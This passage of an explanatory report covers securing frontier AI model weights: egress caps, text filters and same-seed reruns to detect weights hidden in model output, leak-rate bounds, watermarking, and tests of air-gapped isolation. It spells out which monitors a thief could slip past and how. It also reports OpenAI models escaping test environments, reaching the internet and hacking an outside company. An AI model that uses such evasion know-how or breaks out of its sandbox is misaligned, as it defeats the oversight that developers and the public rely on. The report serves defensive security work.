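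Anthropic's next report still listed bandwidth limits as one of ten controls, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary. Anthropic had blacked out caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six. The company also expected weights to become harder to protect as it added computing power from several providers with uneven security.

In 2025, Anthropic called the cap a step toward air-gapped networks, which it thought might eventually be necessary. Its public safety roadmap shows how its view has changed since. In May 2026, Anthropic was skeptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October, it had built prototypes of its main workflows under air-gapped conditions and run workloads in them to test how much air-gapping would reduce productivity, though it had not focused on matching physical security. It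 now plans to run inference in isolated environments "in the near future".

Anthropic has not said how much the prototypes reduced productivity. None of these documents includes the number of gigabytes a day that may leave Anthropic's servers, so outsiders cannot work out whether stealing a model would take hours or months.

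## Checking permitted output for hidden weights

An egress limit controls how much data leaves the servers that hold the weights, but not what the data contains. A thief who has taken over those servers could still hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers sent to an accomplice, a technique called steganography. The developer can't stop sending answers without ending the service, so it has to check them for hidden data.

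### Filters that read the text

If a thief sent encoded weights without disguising them, simple rules could flag the long strings of digits or Base64. Karvonen's *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (2024) suggests also running a small language model over everything that leaves, to measure its perplexity, or how surprising the text is to that model:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

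Here p is the probability the small model gives each token. If every token has a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. Encoded weights look like noise, so their perplexity is higher than that of ordinary prose.

The filter costs little to run and remains useful even if it raises many false alarms. Karvonen calculates that if a developer let through 100 MB of flagged answers a day, a thief would need 20,000 days to take 2 TB that way. The developer can therefore give a customer a list of random numbers on request, even if the filter flags it.

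Filters work much less well if the thief keeps the text natural. A 2002 theorem cited in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* implies that a thief can in principle hide data so well that no practical test of the text alone will find it, provided standard cryptography is sound. Based on earlier work that reached 5 bits per word, Brown and colleagues assume that natural text can carry hidden data equal to at most about a tenth of its size.

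### Rerunning the model with the same seed

A stronger check compares each answer with what the model should have written. Rinberg's team, which includes Keri Warr of Anthropic, first published this defense in November 2025. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and software picks one using a random number generator that starts from a number called the seed. Running the model again with the same weights, request and seed should produce almost exactly the same answer.

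The check works roughly as follows:

1. A trusted machine between the model's servers and the customers logs every request, answer and seed.
2. A separate verification server picks some of these at random.
3. It feeds each request and its answer through a trusted copy of the model in a single pass. This gives the probabilities at every position without writing the answer again, and typically handles three to ten times as many tokens per second as writing does.
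4. It uses the seed to work out which token the model should have picked at each position, and scores how likely an honest server was to pick the token the customer received.
5. It flags tokens with very low scores, and the security team investigates.

The developer can check a random sample of answers instead of all of them. If 1% of answers carried hidden data, a sample of 460 would have a 99% chance of including at least one of them. The thief must not be able to predict which answers the server will check, or they could hide data only in the others.

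A developer that doubts anyone will hide weights in its answers may still want to run such a check to catch bugs. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar method to find faults in AI services. It mentions a bug at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English requests.

### Why an honest rerun differs slightly

Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

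The order in which an AI chip adds numbers depends on the type of chip, its software and how many other requests it is handling, and a different order can slightly change the rounded result. In a mixture-of-experts model, this tiny difference can also send a token to a different expert, which changes the probabilities more. Usually one token is far enough ahead that none of this matters, but when two tokens are nearly tied, rounding can decide between them. Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98% of tokens matched exactly, and that the rest typically had only two or three candidates.

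The verification server has to accept either token in a near-tie, which leaves the thief a small channel. Rinberg's team does not try to guess how a thief would use it, and instead calculates the most that any method could achieve:

hidden bits ≤ sum of log₂(number of acceptable tokens) over all positions

A position in the output can't carry hidden data if only one token is acceptable there, and can carry at most one bit if two are. A stricter threshold makes fewer tokens acceptable, but also flags more legitimate ones.

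### How much a thief could still take

Rinberg's team tested the method on four open models with about 3 billion to 30 billion parameters. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, a thief could use less than 0.5% of the output, so a theft would take more than 200 times as long. The paper's abstract gives the false-positive rate as below 1% (10⁻²), but its list of contributions gives 0.01% (10⁻²%). The charts plot the rate in percent, so 0.01% is probably right.

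The table applies these figures to the 2 TB model and to a copy the thief has compressed 14-fold, with a cap of 100 GB a day. It assumes accomplices receive every answer the service sends, which strongly favors the thief.

| Check on the answers | Share a thief can use | Hidden data per day | Time to take 2 TB | Time to take 143 GB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 100 GB | 20 days | 1.4 days |
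| Text filter | About 10% | 10 GB | 200 days | 14 days |
| Rerun with the same seed | 0.5% | 0.5 GB | 4,000 days | 286 days |

Rerunning the model gives a 200-fold slowdown compared with a service that has no checks, but about a 20-fold slowdown compared with one that has a good text filter.

Brown and colleagues assume that a careful attacker has a 0.1% chance of being caught on any one day. At that rate, an attacker who needs 286 days to get the whole compressed copy out would go unnoticed about three times in four, though by then the developer would probably have a better model.

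Compressing the answers can speed up this theft if the developer uses the saved capacity to send more tokens. The 0.5% is a share of the most a token could carry, about 16 bits, so each token can hide roughly 0.08 bits. If the developer compresses its answers tenfold and serves more customers under the same cap, it sends about 250 billion tokens a day, which could hide 2.5 GB. Stealing the compressed copy of the model would then take 57 days instead of 286. A developer that reruns its answers should therefore limit the number of tokens it sends as well as the number of bytes.

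### When to raise the alarm

Even with a false-positive rate of 0.01%, a thousand 500-token answers with no hidden weights would contain about 50 flagged tokens. The developer cannot treat each flagged token as a theft, and Rinberg's team leaves the developer to decide how to combine the flags.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, an October 2026 follow-up by a team that again includes Warr, shows how much this decision matters. It first tests a rule that raises the alarm at the first token in the most suspicious class. Across 250 answers, this rule raised a false alarm in at least 98% of honest test runs. It also missed every attack by a thief who did not know the seed.

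Their own monitor keeps a running score and updates it after each answer:

new score = old score × (1 + λ × (A − q))

A is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch that rounding does not easily explain, and 0 otherwise. q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain such a mismatch. λ controls how far the score moves, and depends only on earlier answers. The score starts at 1, and the alarm goes off if it reaches 200. When the answers are honest, the score does not rise on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200. The full monitor averages seven such scores, each with a different cutoff for what counts as a mismatch. Allowing for errors in q, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs.

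That guarantee holds only while the requests, model, hardware and software stay as they were when the developer measured q. In a commercial service all of these change often, so the developer would have to measure q again each time, at a time when it is sure nobody has tampered with the servers.

The monitor caught every simulated thief who did not know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. Thieves who knew the seed were much harder to catch, especially on the two mixture-of-experts models, where the monitor caught at most 1.7% of them within 250 answers. Honest reruns of those models differed in about 1.7% of tokens, compared with about 0.5% for the other two, so small deviations were harder to notice. Four models are too few to show that the mixture-of-experts design caused this, but the result is worrying because large models such as Kimi K3 have the same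 design.

On one of those models, thieves leaked 0.03 bits per token without triggering an alarm. At that rate, 100 GB of uncompressed answers a day could hide about 95 MB, and leaking the 143 GB copy would take about four years. An encryption key would need only about 8,400 tokens, or 17 answers of 500 tokens, so the developer should keep keys off these servers if it can.

### What the defense depends on

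The verification server must remain uncompromised, even though the thief has already taken over similar machines. Rinberg's team suggests running it on isolated hardware, with simple code that rarely changes, perhaps managed by a separate team. The server also holds another copy of the weights, so it needs its own egress limit. That limit can be extremely low, because the server only has to report whether each answer passed.

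It is harder to decide how similar the two sets of machines should be. Different chips and software are less likely to share a flaw that a thief could use, but they also produce more rounding differences. Karvonen and colleagues could detect a small change in the settings of Qwen3-30B-A3B when the hardware matched, but not when they pooled results from different types of chip, because the extra noise hid it. On identical machines, special software can remove the noise altogether and close the channel, though the machines then run somewhat slower. A developer that rents several kinds of chip from several cloud companies would find this difficult.

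The thief must also be unable to choose the seed. Someone who can try seeds until one produces a convenient answer can hide data in output where every token is correct. The paper is inconsistent about this, because its formal model of the attack lets outsiders submit seeds while its list of trust assumptions rules this out. Generating every seed on a trusted machine, and not letting customers set one, is safer. Keeping the seed secret from the model's servers would help further, because the monitor quickly caught thieves who didn't know the seed, but a separate machine would then have to pick the tokens at random.

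Some attacks would pass the check. It compares words and ignores timing, so malware could still send data through the delays between tokens unless the developer sends answers at a steady pace. It also cannot detect a model that someone corrupted during training, because the trusted copy would write the same answer.

The experiments cover only text, and the published bound does not cover data hidden in images, speech or video. Many services speed up their models with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them. In some versions, the large model accepts any draft token that is likely enough, so more tokens would be acceptable and the output could hide more data.

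Nobody has published a trial on a frontier model. The largest model in any of these studies has 32 billion parameters, less than a sixtieth as many as the example model. The follow-up also processed one request at a time. Busy servers process many together, which is a common source of rounding differences, so real services may well be noisier than the tests. Rinberg's team thanks a colleague for insights from implementing the scheme "in real-world settings", so someone has apparently tried it, but the paper gives no results from that work. The team presents the defense mainly as a way to get from SL3 to SL4, and as groundwork for SL5.

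### Watermarks that identify a stolen copy

A forensic watermark can show where a stolen copy of a model came from, but it can't prevent the theft. Brown and colleagues hid a 128-bit label in a model by slightly changing randomly chosen weights in one layer. The label can record the time and the data center or server, so a developer can give each site's copy its own label. Computing the watermark took a tenth of a second on one graphics processor.

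The label survived ordinary fine-tuning on 1.2 million tokens. Fewer than 3% of its stored bits changed, and error correction recovered the whole label. But Brown and colleagues did not test whether a thief could deliberately remove it. Compressing the weights heavily and then repairing them with a billion tokens of training would also change them much more than this fine-tuning did.

A watermark would be most useful if stolen weights appeared online, as Llama's did in 2023. The developer could read the watermark to find out which site had leaked the weights, then secure that site before the next model arrived. But the developer needs the stolen weights to read the watermark, and a state that wanted the model for its own use would have no reason to let anyone else see them.

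## Testing whether the isolation is real

Egress limits and output checks only cover links the developer knows about. Supposedly isolated networks often have links their owners have forgotten, so the developer has to test the isolation, and outsiders should test it too.

### How often the separation is missing

The best-known evidence comes from industrial networks, which run equipment such as power grids and pipelines. In May 2011, Sean McGurk of the US Department of Homeland Security told a House of Representatives hearing that in hundreds of assessments at private companies, the department had never found the network that ran the equipment separated from the office network. He said there were 11 direct connections between the two on average, and up to 250 in extreme cases.

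McGurk did not say how many of these companies had claimed an air gap, and they were probably not a random sample. Even so, a company with 250 connections probably didn't know about all of them.

Newer figures are consistent with this. Dragos' *Launched*, which introduces the industrial security company's 2026 annual review, reports poor separation between office and industrial networks in 81% of the company's assessments. Channel Post MEA's *21.5% of Organizations Experienced an ICS/OT Cyber Incident in Past Year* describes a survey of more than 330 professionals by the SANS Institute, a security training organization. Half of the industrial incidents reported began with unauthorized access from outside, often through a connection that another company used for remote maintenance. AI data centers could easily have the same problem, because suppliers of cooling and power equipment like to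 service it remotely.

### Links, radios and stray copies

An assessor should inspect the building first, because a network diagram shows only the links that its author knew about. The assessor follows every cable that leaves the secured rooms to its far end, and lists every device that could send a signal, including Wi-Fi chips on motherboards. Phone and fiber bills may also reveal a line that the company still pays for but its engineers have forgotten. The assessor then tries to reach an internet server from a machine inside by every available route, and to get in from a machine outside.

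The security company Rapid7 counts package mirrors, build systems and test equipment as part of the boundary if they sit between a capable AI agent and the internet. A mirror that automatically downloads any package it lacks is a live link to the internet, even though engineers may think of it as a local copy.

The assessor should also search for copies of the weights outside the boundary. Thiergart said in May 2025 that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own laptops.

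An isolated network fails this check if it has even one unexplained cable. It also fails if someone plugs a laptop into it by day and takes the laptop home at night, though no diagram will show the laptop as a link.

A clean inventory is valid only for the day of the inspection. It is least reliable for detecting radios, because a hidden transmitter can stay silent most of the time. If one transmits for a minute a day, a one-hour sweep at a random time has about a 4% chance of catching it. Permanent receivers would do much better, although a patient attacker can leave a device switched off for months.

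### The record of drives

Each drive that crosses the boundary should appear in the crossing log and in the records of the machines that used it. The assessor compares the log with those records, checks that the drive is in its logged location, and compares the number of bytes on it with the number that reviewers approved.

If a machine's records show a drive that isn't in the log, that is a serious failure. A drive that appears only in the log may be a clerical error, like the two disks at Los Alamos that never existed, but it is also a failure if the developer can't determine whether the drive was stolen or recorded by mistake.

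Spot checks of the log can easily miss a theft. If staff take 50 drives out a week, the log gains 2,600 entries a year. An assessor who checks 50 of those entries and finds no mistakes can be 95% confident only that no more than about 150 of the year's entries are wrong. A thief needs only one crossing, so it is better to have software compare every entry.

Even perfect records reveal nothing about a drive that someone hid in a pocket and used on a machine whose malware erased the evidence.

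### Trial thefts of a dummy model

The SL5 standard builds on a NIST control, *Prevent Exfiltration*, which requires an organization to run exfiltration tests but lets it decide how often. For model weights, a test could work like this:

1. Staff put a dummy model on the servers that hold the real one. A large open model such as Kimi K3, at 1.56 TB, is a good choice because it looks like weights to any monitor and is already public.
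2. Testers get full control of one server, as malware might.
3. They try to send the dummy out by every route in the inventory, including logs, backups and the management network.
4. They try again more quietly, with small pieces from many servers, a heavily compressed copy, an adapter, and a made-up encryption key.
5. Someone outside records how many bytes arrived, and the testers note when the security team noticed, if it did.

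Very few people should know the date, since a team that expects a test will watch more closely than usual.

If the dummy gets out fast enough to be useful to a thief, the network has failed the test. It can also fail if the cap holds but the alarm comes too late. With a cap of 100 GB a day, an alarm on the third day would stop a theft of the full 2 TB model, but a thief taking the 143 GB compressed copy would have finished on the second day.

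The assessor may also find that nobody can tell from the records whether anything left the network. Dragos found adequate monitoring in only 46% of its assessments of industrial networks. Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* reports that in many of Dragos' 2025 cases, the organization had never collected the data needed to determine whether an attack was involved. If a developer has similar gaps, the absence of known thefts is weak evidence that its weights haven't been stolen.

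A security team that catches ten out of ten trial thefts may still miss a quarter of real ones, because a team with a 74% chance of catching each theft would catch all ten about one time in 20. Trials also have to run long enough to show whether anyone would notice a slow theft. At 100 GB a day, stealing the full model takes 20 days, so a weekend test is too short. Trials also cover only the routes the testers thought of.

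### The hardware that caps outgoing data

The device that enforces the cap needs the most thorough testing, because the SL5 standard relies on it to work even when nobody detects the theft. Testers should flood it with traffic from inside the network for weeks while a separate meter on the far side counts every byte. They should also cut its power, change its clock, send it malformed packets, and try to reconfigure it from a server they fully control.

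Some faults appear only when testers deliberately restart or break the device. Suppose a device allows 100 GB of traffic a day, plus a reserve of 20 GB for busy periods, and refills the reserve whenever it restarts. An attacker who can restart it every hour gains up to an extra 480 GB a day. A device that lets all traffic through when it breaks is worse.

External tests cannot rule out a secret command that lifts the cap. If the command includes a 128-bit code, nobody will find it by guessing. Someone has to read the design and the software, take a few samples apart, and confirm that the installed device matches them. If the cap is a slow wire, there is no software to inspect.

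### Staged insiders

For this test, one or two senior managers secretly ask a few employees to break the rules. One employee might try to walk out with a marked drive, while another presses a colleague to approve a transfer quickly. A third could ask the security team to raise the cap because customers are complaining.

Even organizations with a strong reputation for security need to test their isolation. Thiergart's talk gives the example of Google, widely seen as a leader in security, where an engineer took more than 500 documents about chip design.

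A guard who lets someone in without checking them because they look familiar has failed the test. A colleague who notices something odd and tells nobody is nearly as bad. The company should fix the procedure rather than punish the people who made the mistake, because punishment will probably make staff report even less next time.

The person playing the thief in these trials is under much less pressure than a real thief, who may be in debt or have a family under threat. A company cannot ethically recreate that pressure. A trial with one dishonest employee is also weak evidence of how the controls would perform against a state that recruits both people whose approval a transfer needs.

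### Outside red teams

A red team attacks a system with its owner's permission. A team of ten working for three months puts in two and a half person-years of effort. The strongest class of attacker that RAND describes, with 1,000 people working for three years, would put in 3,000 person-years, more than a thousand times as much.

The red team can make up some of the difference if the developer gives it the building plans, the source code, administrator rights on a server and a helper on the staff, then sees how far it gets. This is also a realistic starting point. James Lewis, another witness at the 2011 hearing, said senior intelligence officials had told him they had never seen an unclassified system that nobody had penetrated.

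If the team gets the dummy weights out, the isolation has failed. It is also a bad sign if the team can work inside for weeks without anyone noticing. In 56% of Dragos' penetration tests, the testers abused legitimate tools already on the network without triggering an alert.

If the team gets nothing out, the developer knows only that one group found no way through in the time it had. Thiergart suggested that US intelligence agencies help with red-teaming, and they presumably know methods that commercial testers don't. But an agency may not want to use the best undisclosed flaws it knows of in a test, because that could expose them. Private testers also aren't allowed to use some methods, such as tapping a phone company's cable or tampering with a chipmaker's deliveries without permission.

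### What AI developers say about their isolation

The earliest public report of an air gap at a leading developer comes from unnamed people close to OpenAI, who spoke to the *Financial Times*. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), OpenAI had air-gapped parts of its infrastructure and blocked internet connections on internal systems by default. The article does not specify which parts. OpenAI was selling its models online at the time, so at least some copies of the weights must have been on servers that took requests from the internet.

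In August 2026, OpenAI announced tighter isolation after its models escaped a test environment that it had "tested and validated" and broke into an outside company's systems. The same month, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) promised isolated test environments and stronger protection and encryption of weights, because of an upcoming model's hacking ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes network controls meant to stop a single compromised workload from reaching the internet by itself. The company said the work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and that many workloads were still on hold. These delays are modest evidence that the isolation really changed, since a new label alone would not have caused them.

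*OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026) reports that by October, OpenAI's models in training were using a stored copy of the web instead of the live internet. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the company had its strongest models attack the new boundaries, and that the models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between isolated tasks. This is OpenAI's most useful statement for judging its isolation, because it describes failures.

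Anthropic has made similar changes. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that tests of hacking ability should by default have no internet access and connect only to the model's own API. Anthropic's egress controls and prototypes of air-gapped work are more relevant to protecting weights, but the published security measures that include the egress controls target non-state attackers.

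Most of these statements are about keeping a model from getting out rather than keeping spies away from its weights. Both require closing routes to the internet, but a developer could contain a model well and still protect its weights badly. For example, a model can practice tasks in an offline environment while its weights sit on servers that hundreds of employees can reach over the company network.

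### What outsiders have checked

No outside assessor appears to have published a test of whether weights could leave a leading developer's network. The closest thing is a 91-page analysis of the July incident by two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events between July 7 and July 13. The analysis therefore can't show whether the controls OpenAI added afterward work.

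Government bodies in the US and UK have also tested OpenAI's systems. OpenAI's examples are security tests of its products and tests of its safeguards against biological misuse, neither of which would reveal a forgotten network cable in a data center.

Other outside opinions come from people who have not inspected the networks. In what he called a personal assessment, Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4 and some much further behind. That fits fairly well with the *Financial Times* report of December 2026 that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3, which would mean little progress in a year and a half. Security experts quoted in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) thought ordinary network restrictions might no longer be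 enough for testing the models best at hacking, and that air-gapped environments might be essential.

An outsider can sometimes find a weakness by reading what a company has promised. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that model weights are no more secure than the cloud companies that host them. It says Anthropic had committed to withstanding corporate espionage teams, including those at its own hosts, and probably could not. Anthropic's deputy head of security replied that a policy update, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern. The post's author took this to mean that Anthropic counts executives at its cloud providers as sophisticated insiders. If so, Anthropic could pass a test of its policy that doesn't include an attack by those executives, even though they may be well placed to get at the weights.

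### Weak substitutes that keep the name

A harsher criticism from the high-security world is that organizations ask for protection against a state, learn that it requires full isolation, refuse because of the cost, then install something much weaker and treat it as equivalent. RAND's measures for SL5 leave some room for this because they include "strict limitation of external connections to the completely isolated network", and a completely isolated network would have no external connections.

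A weaker arrangement, such as a capped link, can still be worth having if managers don't mistake it for an air gap.

An assessor who doesn't want to rely on the label "air-gapped" can ask how many links cross the boundary, how many bytes a day they can carry outward, how many drives left last month, and when someone last tested the defenses by trying to steal a dummy model. The developer could publish at least the date and result of that test without helping an attacker much, but none of the leading developers appears to have done so.
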